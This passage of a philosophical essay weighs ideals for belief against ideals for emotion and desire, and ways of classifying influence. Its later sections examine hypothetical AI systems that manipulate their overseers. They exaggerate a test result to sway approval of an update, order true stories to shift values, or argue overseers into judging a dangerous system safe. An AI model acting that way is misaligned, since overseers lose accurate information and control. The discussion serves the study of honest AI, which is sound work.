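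This is the best reply to the worry about relevance, since the rule is the same for both donors and doesn't favour either one's aims. As with Noggle's ideal for desire, we can't apply the rule to someone without knowing what she values. Some people will want a less neutral rule, on which the donor ought to think about the famine even if she only wants to please her brother, just as a callous thief ought to feel guilty. They need a view about what really matters, which they can't get from the standards of truth and evidence.

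Philip Kitcher makes a related point about science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). Scientists could easily collect more truths by counting the grains of sand on one beach after another, but nobody thinks they should. Kitcher argues that they seek significant truths, and that significance depends on people's practical and intellectual interests. He compares theories to maps, since a walker and a motorist need different maps of the same place and both maps can be accurate. One objection is that some truths, such as the structure of DNA, are significant in themselves because they explain so much. Kitcher doubts that we can identify such truths without considering what people want to understand. Even if he is wrong about DNA, explanatory power doesn't determine which truths matter in ordinary decisions. The share of a donation that goes on salaries explains hardly anything, but it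 may be just what a donor needs to know.

Relevance is harder to separate from values than the other ideals. The weights that James described, and perhaps the stakes too, belong to the standard for believing something outright, but we can often use credences instead. The standard for credences is incomplete without priors, but people mostly choose between priors by asking what the world is like. Rudner's and Douglas's arguments concern how people act on that standard and gather the evidence they apply it to. In each case an adviser can do much to keep his own values out by reporting a credence, the strength of the evidence or a range, and leaving the remaining judgments to the listener. But we can't state the ideal of relevance without mentioning a purpose or a situation in which some things matter more than others.

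An adviser also can't solve the problem by telling his listener everything. Noggle points out that flooding someone with irrelevant information is another way to manipulate her, since it keeps her from concentrating on what is relevant. At one line a second, she would need nearly three hours to read a record of 10,000 lines, and whoever arranged the lines would have decided what she sees before her attention fades. Asking her what she wants to know and why may be the best the adviser can do, but he would then be finding out what she values.

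## Are ideals for belief less disputed than ideals for desire and emotion?

Even if an adviser finds out what his listener values, people can still disagree about whether he misled her. He might tell her only what bears on her question, and others might say it wasn't good evidence.

To judge whether ideals for belief are less disputed than ideals for emotion, we should compare general standards with general standards and cases with cases. Comparing a general standard for belief with hard cases about emotion makes belief look less disputed than it is. Hardly anyone objects to "believe what the evidence supports" or to "feel what the situation calls for". But families argue for years about whether a daughter should still be angry with her father, and people also argue for years about whether a particular man committed a murder.

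### What philosophers think

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Several questions were about belief, desire and morality, but none was about when an emotion is fitting. The figures below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, show how many philosophers accepted or leaned towards each answer. Between 888 and 1,719 philosophers answered each question.

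| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Can two people with the same evidence rationally disagree? | Yes 70%, no 19% |
| Can the justification of a belief depend on things outside the believer's awareness? | Yes (externalism) 51%, no (internalism) 36% |
| Whose view of practical reason is right? | Aristotle's 39%, Hume's 31%, Kant's 19% |
| What makes a life go well? | A list of objective goods 53%, satisfied desires 19%, good experiences 13% |
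| Is moral realism (roughly, the view that there are moral facts) true? | Yes 62%, no 26% |

The first and last rows show similar majorities, but neither measures how much people dispute an ideal. Two moral realists can disagree about every moral question, and someone who denies that there are moral facts may be as angry about cruelty as anyone else. Similarly, the 70 percent who accept permissivism presumably don't expect that sharing all the evidence would end every dispute about what to believe.

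Philosophers seem to be divided about theories of belief as well as theories of desire. They look more divided about practical reason, but that question offered three answers instead of two. They agree more about some cases. About 80 percent think there is an external world and scepticism about it is mistaken. In ethics, 82 percent think abortion in the first trimester is permissible in ordinary circumstances and 75 percent think capital punishment is impermissible, although they split almost evenly between three general moral theories. But 48 percent think it is permissible to eat meat and most of the rest don't, so they would probably disagree about the man who makes his sister feel guilty for eating it.

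### What people think others should believe

Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, cite a survey in which 78 percent of participants agreed, for example, that it is important to them to be able to justify their beliefs using rational arguments and evidence. Their own experiments test what happens when the evidence and a moral consideration favor different beliefs.

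In the first experiment, 839 American adults each read one of six stories. In one, Adam learns that the campus police have found cocaine in the room of his old friend John. John lives alone, has been missing classes, and has been seen with drug dealers, but he insists he is innocent and asks Adam to trust him. Participants imagined that an advanced AI had scanned Adam's brain and used everything in it to estimate the probability that John was innocent. They gave that estimate, then the highest and lowest estimates the evidence would allow, first for the AI and then for Adam. Finally, they said what Adam ought to believe.

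Across the six stories, participants said on average that the most accurate estimate of the hopeful outcome's likelihood was 31 percent, but that the character ought to believe it was 41 percent. Fifty-three percent recommended a more hopeful belief than the one they had called most accurate, and about 17 percent recommended a belief more hopeful than any they had said the character's evidence allowed.

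The effect was largest for a newly married man who learns that 70 percent of marriages like his end in divorce. Participants put the chance that his marriage would last at 49 percent, but thought he ought to believe it was 68 percent. This might be because confidence helps a marriage last, so the hopeful belief partly makes itself true. That can't explain the effect in John's case, because nothing Adam believes now can change whose cocaine it was. The effect there was smaller, at 44 percent compared with 39, and only 9 percent of participants went beyond what they thought the evidence allowed. There was no significant effect in a story about whether a woman is a surgeon or a nurse.

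Perhaps participants accepted evidence as the standard for belief but thought that loyalty sometimes outweighs it. This would fit the people who recommended beliefs beyond what they themselves thought the evidence allowed. It fits the second experiment less well. In that experiment, Adam tells everything he knows to Jasmine, who has drifted away from John but would be upset to think that anyone gets involved in drugs. Some participants read that both decided John was innocent, Adam out of loyalty and Jasmine because she preferred to think so. Others read that both decided he was guilty. The 1,021 participants each read this story or one of three others like it. They rated the hopeful belief as better supported by evidence when the believer had a moral reason for it (3.87 versus 3.37 on a seven-point scale), even though both believers had the same evidence. They also rated it as more justified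 and permissible (5.02 versus 4.34).

James's view offers one defence of these participants, because a loyal friend may mind wrongly condemning John more than wrongly trusting him. This makes their answers reasonable, but it also means that people can agree that beliefs need enough evidence and still disagree about whether Adam has enough.

People apply similar standards to themselves. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found, in samples of 122 and 225 Americans, that people sometimes hold morally desirable beliefs and feel justified in them even when they think they lack evidence. In later studies, participants recognised that moral considerations had biased their reasoning and still rated that reasoning as ideal.

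When no moral consideration is involved, people seem to think that beliefs should follow the evidence. In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz gave participants stories about people like Nancy, who has no interest in Delaware's state beverage but learns from a reliable friend that it is milk. Participants generally agreed that these people ought to believe what they have learned, though many found it hard to accept that someone like Nancy had nothing to gain from believing it.

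Studies in other countries mostly concern what people count as knowledge. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported large cultural differences in such judgments, but *Cross-Cultural Universality of Knowledge Attribution* argues that the judgments are strikingly similar across cultures. *Registered Replication Report* describes a study in which 4,724 people in 19 regions judged Gettier cases, where someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, as when a man reads the right time from a stopped clock. The findings support the view that ordinary people, like most philosophers, distinguish such beliefs from knowledge.

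*A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, speaking 14 languages. When a story fixed how much evidence a character had, raising the stakes didn't noticeably change whether participants said she knew. But when participants had to say how much evidence she would need in order to know, they asked for more if the stakes were higher. The same pattern appeared across cultures, so people everywhere may have conflicting intuitions about the question that divides Fantl and McGrath from their opponents.

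These results suggest that many standards for belief are widely shared. But none of the participants in these experiments also answered comparable questions about desires or emotions, so the results don't directly show which ideals people dispute more.

### The parity argument

Some philosophers distrust moral standards because people disagree about them so much, or because moral facts would be very odd. *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* surveys a common reply, that the same reasoning would also undermine subjects we don't want to give up. People disagree widely about religion, for example, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether God exists.

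The best-known version is a reply to the moral error theory. Error theorists say that moral judgments presuppose categorical reasons, which are reasons people have regardless of what they want, and that there are no such reasons, so moral judgments are false. Terence Cuneo replied in *The Normative Web* (2007) that judgments about what we ought to believe also presuppose categorical reasons, as Kelly's example about Russell suggests. So if there are no categorical reasons, nobody has a reason to believe anything, including the error theory. Cuneo, and later Richard Rowland, conclude that we should reject the error theory. If they are right, we can't defend the asymmetry claim by saying that the standards for guilt and anger involve a mysterious "ought" while the standards for belief don't.

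Chris Heathwood thinks moral and epistemic reasons differ. He uses G. E. Moore's open question argument, which says that we can know an act would produce the most happiness and still sensibly ask whether it is right. According to Heathwood, we can't know that one claim is evidence for another and still sensibly ask whether the first is a reason to believe the second. We might therefore explain reasons for belief entirely in terms of evidence, and evidence in terms of what makes a claim more probable, without mentioning any "ought". David Papineau compares judgments about belief to saying that a chess player ought to move her queen. This can be true given the rules and aims of chess, but it has no authority over someone who would rather not play.

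*Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* points out several places where an "ought" might return. If it is reasonable to believe whatever is likely given one's information, we still have to say how likely is likely enough. We must also say what counts as a person's information, and the natural answer is what she knows or justifiably believes. Finally, we may have to explain the probabilities themselves in terms of how confident a reasonable person would be. The disputes about thresholds and priors that come up again here don't refute Heathwood, but they make it harder for him to say that we can tell what the evidence supports without a normative judgment.

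Christopher Cowie makes a different objection to the parity argument in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, arguing that its two main premises are in tension. Roughly, the more closely reasons for belief resemble moral reasons, the less cause someone who rejects moral reasons has to accept reasons for belief. In his 2019 book *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*, he argues that the moral error theory leaves our judgments about belief intact. Jonas Olson and Bart Streumer go further and accept an error theory about both moral judgments and judgments about belief. They say there can be strong evidence for this theory even if nobody has a reason to believe it. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) likewise concludes that objections to rejecting the parity argument will do little to persuade people who already deny that categorical reasons exist.

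If Heathwood is right, how much this supports the asymmetry claim depends on which ideals we compare. We may be able to describe fit with the evidence without an "ought", but we can do the same for Noggle's ideal for desire, and perhaps for fear of injury, though not for anger or guilt. So Heathwood's reply distinguishes belief from some emotions but not from every ideal for desire. Even if Cuneo is right that moral and epistemic reasons have the same kind of authority, people could still agree much more about one than the other.

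### What counts as evidence

In the story about Adam and John, participants allowed Adam to be more hopeful than an AI with the same information. On average, they said his evidence allowed an estimate as high as 67 percent, compared with 58 percent for the AI. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that friends are obliged to give each other's testimony extra weight. Someone who thinks John's word should count the same for everybody would say Adam is fooling himself.

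People disagree more deeply about religion. In an example from an online discussion of corrigibility, a man asks an AI to help him survive, and it converts him to a religion because a church support group would improve his chances. Some people would call this manipulation, but those responsible for stopping the AI from manipulating him allow it because they regard religious instruction as education, or wrongly assume that he does.

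Suppose the AI shows him scripture, the reports of people who say they have met God, and the opinions of theologians. A believer may count all of this as testimony from reliable sources. An atheist may think that scripture is no better evidence that God exists than a novel is that its hero exists. Both can accept that the man should believe what the evidence supports. But to decide whether scripture is reliable, they would have to ask whether God inspired it, and they disagree about whether God exists. Training in philosophy doesn't remove the disagreement. Of the philosophers who answered PhilPapers' question about God, 67 percent favoured atheism and 19 percent favoured theism.

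The AI's reason for converting him leaves less to dispute. The support group, like a bribe, is not evidence for the belief. If the AI had a credence of 0.1 in God's existence and set out to raise the man's to 0.9, it would be manipulating him by Noggle's 1996 standard even if God exists. Many believers would object to this too. Pascal might not, since he argued that the expected benefits of believing in God justify trying to believe.

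Disagreements about which experts to trust are often easier to narrow. Suppose one parent trusts the national health agency about a vaccine and another trusts a doctor who has broken with it. If the doctor predicts thousands of injuries within a year and they don't happen, his record gets worse. The second parent may still reject the figures because they come from the agency she distrusts, but people outside the agency can test the prediction by looking for the injuries themselves.

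Belief therefore seems to differ from the other two levers in degree. People appear to agree about the ideals for belief partly because those ideals are stated abstractly, and they agree less when asked what the ideals require of Adam. But some agreement remains in particular cases. If a video turned up of someone else hiding the cocaine in John's room, nearly everyone would agree that John was innocent. They could still disagree about whether Adam should have believed him before seeing it, and about whether John should now resent the friends who didn't. This sort of agreement is easiest to reach about truth, at least on questions people can check. Agreeing on whether a belief fits the evidence can be as hard as agreeing on whether an emotion fits its object, and harder than agreeing on whether someone should be afraid of a tornado.

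## How should influence be classified when it runs through emotion to belief, or through belief to desire?

Someone who hears that a tornado is coming believes it, becomes afraid, and wants to get to the cellar. Her fear also keeps her listening to the radio, so she learns more about the tornado's path. Most influence, like this warning, changes beliefs, emotions and desires. An advertiser tells people things about a car to make them want it, and a campaigner may frighten people to make them believe that something is dangerous.

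This makes it hard to say what the asymmetry claim covers. If the claim is right, we can judge influence on people's beliefs while knowing less about their values than we need to judge influence on their desires or emotions. But nearly all talk changes some belief first. If that makes it influence on belief, an AI that tells its overseer only true and well-supported things meets the standard, even if it chose those things to change what she cares about. We could instead classify influence by the desire it produces. But people who try to influence others usually want them to do something, and people rarely do anything without wanting to, so the ideals for belief would then apply to little except talk that satisfies idle curiosity.

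### Three rules

We could classify an influence by the first belief, desire or emotion it changes, and judge it only by the ideal for that state (the first-change rule). We could instead look only at the last state to change before the person acts (the last-change rule). Or we could test each state along the way against its own ideal, and find fault if the influence pushed any state away from its ideal (the every-link rule).

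Suppose a man's sister is worried about a mole he has, but he keeps putting off seeing a doctor. She tells him, falsely, that his employer now requires a check-up, and he makes an appointment. Under the first-change rule, she is at fault because she gave him a false belief. Under the last-change rule, she probably isn't, because he now wants to do what he thinks he has most reason to do, which is also what a better-informed version of himself would want for him. Many of us would forgive her, but that doesn't mean she didn't manipulate him. Massimo Renzo, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we can manipulate people into doing what they have reason to do if we get them to do it for the wrong reason. Under the every-link rule, the man's belief is faulty and his desire is fine, which seems to describe accurately what his sister did.

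The last-change rule also has trouble with conditioning. Noggle thinks conditioning can give people desires without changing their beliefs, as in the story of Skinner's students, who conditioned him to lecture from the hallway. Suppose that a week later Skinner decided his voice carried better from there, and a colleague's measurements then confirmed it. The last change is to a true and well-supported belief, and his desire now agrees with what he judges best. Another lecturer might have read the measurements first and moved to the hallway because of them. Both end up with the same belief and desire, but only Skinner spent a week wanting to stand somewhere he saw no reason to stand. To see what his students did to him, we have to look at the earlier change in his desire.

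The first-change rule classifies both cases correctly. It does worse when an influence starts well and goes wrong later, as when someone's reasonable fear of a disease leads him to believe absurd things about how it spreads.

### From belief to desire

A man is about to walk to a shop when a neighbour tells him truthfully that it is closed. He stops wanting to go. The neighbour has changed one of his desires, but hardly anyone would ask about his values before deciding that she hadn't manipulated him. She gave him a fact and he worked out what it meant for his plans.

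Suppose an overseer must decide whether to approve an update to an AI system. Approving it is worth +10 to her if the update is safe and −10 if it isn't, and declining is worth 0. If her credence that it is safe is p, the expected value of approving is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. At a credence of 0.6 this is +2, so she wants to approve. An assistant then shows her a test result that lowers her credence to 0.4. The expected value falls to −2, so she now wants to decline, even though she cares as much as before about a safe update and an unsafe one.

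To judge the assistant's influence here, we can ask whether the result justified the drop. Moving from 0.6 to 0.4 means moving from odds of 3 to 2 in favour of safety to odds of 2 to 3, which is right if the result is 2.25 times as likely when an update is unsafe as when it is safe. Suppose the true figure is only 1.25, and the assistant exaggerated. Her credence should then have fallen to about 0.55, which gives an expected value of about +0.9, and she should still want to approve. We can find this mistake without knowing what +10 and −10 stand for. (We do need them to know that the mistake changed her decision.)

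Suppose the assistant leaves her credence at 0.6 but gets her to mind an unsafe update twice as much, so that it is worth −20 to her. The expected value of approving is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, as before. She makes the same choice as she did after the test result, so we couldn't tell from her choice whether her credence or her desire had changed. But no test result will show whether −20 is the right number. It might be right if she had been careless about people's safety before.

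Even this contrast depends on why the number changed. If she had just learned that a failure would affect 2,000 people rather than 1,000, the −20 would reflect a new belief and her existing concern for each person affected. A value in a decision problem usually combines many beliefs about consequences with what someone finally cares about, and we have to separate the two to say that an influence has changed a final desire.

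Steven Byrnes and Max Harms, who both write about AI safety, discussed this in the comments on Byrnes's essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Harms could not define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, so as a stopgap he proposed penalising an AI for both. The AI would have to leave a person's values as they would have been if it had done nothing. He admitted that this would discourage it even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the penalty would discourage more than that, because even a plain fact can change what a person wants.

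Harms agreed about facts, and said he worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. But he had meant to protect only his terminal values, which are roughly what this reference calls final desires. His AI could tell him that the store was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless it needed to counteract some other pressure on him.

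Byrnes said he had imagined only two options. An AI could avoid changing what a person is trying to do now, but then it couldn't mention the store. Or it could avoid changing what the person would want after ideal reflection, but he didn't know how to give that motivation to the brain-like AI he studies. Harms described a middle course, using an example from his own drive home. He had planned to go by way of a small town, but took a detour when he learned that an accident had closed the road. He no longer wanted to reach the town, but he hadn't changed how he judged outcomes. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his original objection. He still thought the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals was too complex and abstract for him to know how to make an AI care about it.

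Harms seems right about the store and the road. The pig example is harder, because the same story can affect people differently. Suppose one man already wants, for its own sake, that no animal should suffer, but has never thought about how farmers keep pigs. The story makes him care about conditions on pig farms in much the way that Harms started to care about the detour. Another man has never cared what happens to animals, and the story makes him care. Only the second man has acquired a new final desire. To know whether its story would give someone a new final desire, an AI would have to know what he already cared about. So applying Harms's distinction requires an AI to learn about people's values, though not to approve of them.

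The distinction also depends on where a chain of reasons stops. Harms says that he wanted to get home for comfort, among other things, so the desire was instrumental, but he treated it as terminal for the sake of the example. This doesn't affect the road example, because he would take the detour either way. It would matter if an assistant persuaded him that he would be just as comfortable in a hotel. If he wanted to be at home only for the comfort, the assistant has changed his plan. If he wanted to be at home for its own sake, he has either lost something he cared about or been told something irrelevant to why he wanted to be there.

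### From emotion to belief

De Sousa observed that emotions influence which questions people ask. Emotions can therefore change what a person believes without giving her any new information. Suppose a driver has read statistics about texting at the wheel that put her risk of a serious crash over the next ten years at 1 in 100. She has never applied them to herself and, if asked, would guess 1 in 1,000. A photograph of a real crash frightens her, she thinks about what she has read, and her estimate rises to 1 in 100.

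The photograph influenced her through fear, but her new belief fits her evidence better than her old one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes graphic portrayals of the dangers of texting while driving as influence that isn't obviously manipulative, even when the audience learns nothing new. If her estimate had risen to 1 in 10, it would have gone from ten times too low to ten times too high.

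The case is less clear for a driver who has never read the statistics. She already knew that people crash while texting, and a photograph of one crash is hardly any evidence of how often it happens. If her estimate still rises to 1 in 100, it is accurate by luck. Photographs of shark attacks could raise swimmers' estimates in the same way, and would leave them badly wrong about the danger.

Psychologists call an emotion integral to a judgment if it responds to what the person is judging, and incidental if it comes from somewhere else. The driver's fear is integral to her judgment about texting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious because her employer may be planning a large layoff. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoff so that she will be too anxious to resist him. Her anxiety is incidental to her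 judgment about the holidays, although it may be exactly as strong as her situation at work deserves.

An emotion can therefore be fitting and still distort a judgment if it arises in the wrong discussion. Noggle's ideal that emotions should make things stand out only as much as they matter explains what is wrong with the reminder, but whether it applies depends on the details. If Jill's family lived a long flight away and Jack's lived down the road, the possible loss of her salary would be a good reason to think about the fare.

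In *Mood as Information*, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (2003) look back on two experiments they published in 1983, which tested whether people mistake incidental moods for reactions to what they are judging. In the first, students sat in a small soundproofed room. Schwarz and Clore told some of them that the room seemed to make people tense and depressed, and others that it made people elated. The students then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated their satisfaction with life. A sad mood affected the ratings less when students could blame it on the room, and more when they thought the room should have cheered them up. The explanations did not change the effect of happy moods in this way.

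In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students said they were more satisfied on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather, for instance by asking about it. Schwarz and Clore think that people judge a thing by implicitly asking themselves how they feel about it, and that they use whatever feeling they find unless they have a reason to doubt its relevance.

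Later studies have cast doubt on the effect of the weather. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless reported on more than a million Americans interviewed over five years. Most weather conditions had no relation to how satisfied people said they were, and the few effects they found were tiny. Data Colada, a blog about research methods in the behavioural sciences, discusses a study by Feddersen and colleagues that followed the same people over time. This let the researchers remove lasting differences between people, which made up about half of the variation in the answers. The blog concludes that the data are overwhelmingly inconsistent with current weather affecting reported life satisfaction, but that this doesn't show the theory to be wrong. According to Data Colada, Schwarz's view is that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not weather or life satisfaction.

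That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it does little to support the telephone experiment, because if rain doesn't lower people's ratings, asking about the rain can't remove its effect. These data don't bear on the experiment in the soundproofed room, which doesn't depend on the weather, but that experiment alone provides much less evidence than the two together once seemed to.

Moods can also push a judgment in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of research on incidental and integral feelings, describes a study in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room and then rated their lives and their housing. The pleasant room made them more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing, presumably because their own rooms looked worse by comparison. So neither an influencer who puts people in a good mood nor an observer can tell from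 the mood alone which way a belief will move.

These studies asked people to rate their lives, and such ratings are hard to check against facts. Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues studied estimates of risk, which are closer to ordinary beliefs. Research by Lerner and Dacher Keltner, which Schwarz and Clore cite, found that fear and anger have different effects although both are unpleasant, with fearful people tending to be pessimistic about risks and angry people optimistic. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger comes with one of certainty and control.

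Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans in November 2001, about two months after the September 11 attacks. They had some participants focus on what made them afraid about the attacks and others on what made them angry. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. People who already felt more afraid or more angry before the experiment showed the same pattern.

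Both emotions were responses to the attacks, and we might disagree about how much of each was fitting. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so on average the two groups should have had the same information about the risks. Unless that information happened to support both sets of estimates equally well, at least one group's estimates had moved away from what it supported. We can conclude this without deciding how angry or afraid Americans ought to have been, although we would need to know the actual risks to say which group was further off. This is good evidence for part of the asymmetry claim. When an emotion leads to a belief, we can often find a fault in the belief without judging the emotion.

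The 1983 experiments suggest another check, asking whether the person would still hold the belief if she knew where her feeling came from. This works best for moods. Schwarz and Clore point out that anger, unlike a bad mood, is about something in particular, so we are less likely to mistake it for a response to something else. They think anger may influence unrelated judgments most after it has faded into irritability. If so, Jack might have more success if he mentions the layoffs at breakfast and the holidays at dinner, when Jill is on edge but no longer thinking about why. The check doesn't help with exaggerated integral fear, because someone who thinks she has a 1 in 10 chance of a crash already knows that the photograph frightened her and holds the belief anyway.

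### Six cases

| Case | What changes, in order | First-change rule | Last-change rule | Every-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a crash corrects a driver's low estimate of the risk | Fear, then a belief | No fault if her fear fits the danger | No fault if her evidence supports the new estimate | No fault if both conditions hold |
| Jack reminds Jill of the layoffs to get his way about the holidays | Anxiety, then a desire to give in | Fault, because her anxiety makes something irrelevant stand out | Fault only if she still thinks she shouldn't give in | Fault in the anxiety, and perhaps in the desire |
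| A neighbour says truthfully that the shop is closed | A belief, then an instrumental desire | No fault | No fault | No fault |
| A sister's lie gets her brother to see a doctor | A belief, then a sensible desire | Fault | No fault | Fault in the belief |
| True stories about pigs change what a man finally cares about | Beliefs and feelings, then a final desire | No fault if the first story is true or the feeling it arouses fits | Depends on the ideal for final desires | No fault in the beliefs; the desire remains in dispute |
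| Students condition Skinner, who later finds a good reason to stand in the hallway | A desire, then a belief | Fault | No fault | Fault in the desire when he acquired it |

The last-change rule does worst. It excuses the sister and Skinner's students, and it also excuses Jack if Jill gets so anxious that she decides a quiet evening is worth a week with his parents. It also makes skilful manipulation look better than clumsy manipulation, because a manipulator with time to bring his victim's judgment into line with her new desire leaves no conflict between the two.

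The first-change rule agrees with the every-link rule about fault in most of these cases, but it has a weakness the table doesn't show, which is that we often can't say which state changed first. When Paul stirs up Peter's anger at Mary, one of Peter's beliefs changes at the same moment if Nussbaum is right about anger, but perhaps not if Srinivasan is. It would be strange to have to settle their dispute before we could say whether Paul had manipulated Peter. Under the every-link rule we don't have to, because we would look at both Peter's anger and any belief that came with it, whichever came first.

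The every-link rule therefore seems best, though one could object that it is too strict. A doctor who makes a joke before explaining a treatment may leave her patient slightly too hopeful, and few of us would call that manipulation. Every account based on ideals has this problem, since none specifies how large a shortfall must be to count, but the every-link rule makes it worse by adding more links to check. It seems reasonable to ignore small shortfalls that nobody relied on and to pay more attention to the links that the influencer chose because they would work.

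It could also seem to require complete knowledge of a person's mind. In practice, we can often skip a link that she supplies herself. When the neighbour mentions the closed shop, she doesn't have to check that the man's new plan suits his aims, because he is in a better position to do that than she is. This is where the asymmetry claim is most useful. If an influence works only by giving someone beliefs, and she then uses them to pursue things she already wanted, a standard for belief covers nearly all of what the influencer did. (An influencer who knows that she reasons badly about some subject, and relies on it, can't use this excuse.)

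We can't skip a link in the same way when it ends in a new final desire. If the second man comes to care about pigs after hearing true stories about them, he has gained a new desire, not worked out how to satisfy an old one. A follower of Hume would say his new desire can't be faulty. Parfit could say he has noticed a reason that was always there. Someone who thinks people already care too much about farm animals will say the stories led him astray. The every-link rule shows where they disagree but can't settle the matter, since its ideals come from elsewhere.

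A change in final desires can also be suspicious as a whole even if no single step is. One reply to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes a hypothetical AI with a long list of experiences that would change how much weight a person gives to cats compared with dogs. The first experience moves her by 1/2, and each later one has half the effect of the one before. Suppose there are ten true stories, five that favour cats and five that favour dogs. If she hears the cat stories first, they move her about 0.97 towards cats and the dog stories move her back by only 0.03, so she ends up about 0.94 closer to cats. Hearing the dog stories first would leave her closer to dogs by the same amount.

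She hears the same ten stories in either order. Each one is true, and the sympathy it arouses may be fitting. An AI could get her to prefer cats just by choosing the order. We could call the order misleading if there were a correct weight for her to end up with, but people disagree about that, and she may have had no settled view before she started. Mixing the stories evenly doesn't remove the problem, because one still has to come first, and the first has more effect than the other nine put together.

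Word choice raises a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survive it than when told that 10 percent die. Both statements are true, and a patient who understands either should have a credence of 0.9 that she will survive. If the wording changes her choice, it presumably does so by making her feel safer or more afraid. To judge that effect on her emotions, a surgeon would have to know how afraid a person should be of a 1 in 10 chance of death. Giving her both figures might not solve the problem, because he would still have to say one of them first.

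## Can an AI avoid manipulating its overseers' beliefs without knowing what they value?

The surgeon's choice between "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die" was hard only because his wording affects how his patient feels. If he had to get only her credence right, either sentence would do, and he wouldn't need to know what she values. We might hope that an AI can likewise avoid manipulating its overseers' beliefs without knowing what they value.

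The hopeful argument is that an AI can avoid manipulating its overseers' beliefs, without any model of what they value, by saying only true and well-supported things. Whether a statement is true, and how well the evidence supports it, doesn't depend on who hears it, so other people can check. Developers can therefore train and test an AI to meet this standard, and an AI that met it wouldn't give its overseers false or unsupported beliefs.

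### The valet and the photo albums

Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, accepts a cautious version of this hope, but his main example shows that truthfulness doesn't rule out manipulation. A valet works for an ageing billionaire who is dividing his fortune among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet could change the will without saying anything false, just by putting a few good pictures of one nephew on top. Armstrong thinks the valet should bring a representative selection or, better, ask which criteria the billionaire wants to use and choose photos that bear on them.

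Asking the billionaire what he values may not be enough. Suppose he says he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him, or what he should do about the photos if the coaxing fails. The problem is harder if the billionaire decides to give his money to a good charity and wants the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress administrative costs, health, or animals, and any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas.

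Armstrong concludes that, outside a few simple cases, an AI can't avoid manipulating people unless it works out what they truly value. It could learn to avoid a list of obviously bad techniques, but that would be pointless if it could still talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. To detect manipulation, we would have to compare where the person ended up with where she ideally should have. Armstrong makes a partial exception for getting an AI to give accurate and informative answers. That problem is also unsolved, but he thinks it may be solvable by training on examples or by formal methods.

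An earlier post on the same forum ranked the problems in the opposite order. Its writer thought we could prevent some manipulation by forbidding an AI to aim at certain outcomes, without having to describe the overseer's mind. He or she thought deception was much harder to define, because we can't tell whether a message will make someone's beliefs more accurate unless we know how she thinks, and a lie sometimes makes a biased person's beliefs more accurate. Suppose an overseer halves every risk figure she hears because she assumes that engineers exaggerate. If the risk is 10 percent and the AI says so, she will believe it is 5 percent, but if the AI says 20 percent, she will believe the correct figure.

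This is a real difficulty for the hopeful argument. To inform this overseer well, the AI has to know how she reasons, but it can learn that without learning what she values. It can also avoid the difficulty honestly, by telling her that the risk is 10 percent and that nobody has exaggerated the figure.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that people could protect themselves by asking questions. If he asked an AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation and it said it wanted him to believe something, he could tell it to stop. If it lied, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency, unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. Wei Dai replied that an AI could answer honestly and still mislead someone. He imagined one that openly offers to lay out the arguments for and against valuing something, but gives some kinds of argument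 too much weight. It also works hard to make its arguments easy to follow, which makes them very convincing. The user could question it at length, find nothing wrong, and end up with a mistaken view.

Wei Dai was mostly worried about values, but he noted that the same thing could happen with facts. An AI that overrated laboratory tests and underrated reports from users could honestly argue its overseers into thinking that a dangerous system was safe. With facts, the overseers at least have a remedy, because they can compare the AI's predictions with the accidents that later happen.

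### Truthful statements and honest systems

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed proposal for requiring AI to tell the truth. They call an AI honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. They prefer to enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, because it is hard to tell what an AI believes, and because an honest AI that could gain by saying something false would have an incentive to start believing it.

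Evans and colleagues also distinguish narrow truthfulness from broad truthfulness. A narrowly truthful AI avoids stating falsehoods. A broadly truthful AI also avoids misleading people with true statements, and it is clear, informative and open about what it doesn't know. They want AI to be broadly truthful, but they propose the narrow standard first because it is easier to specify and check. Evaluators would look for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They would ignore why the AI made the statement and how any particular listener reacted to it, and would almost always let the AI stay silent.

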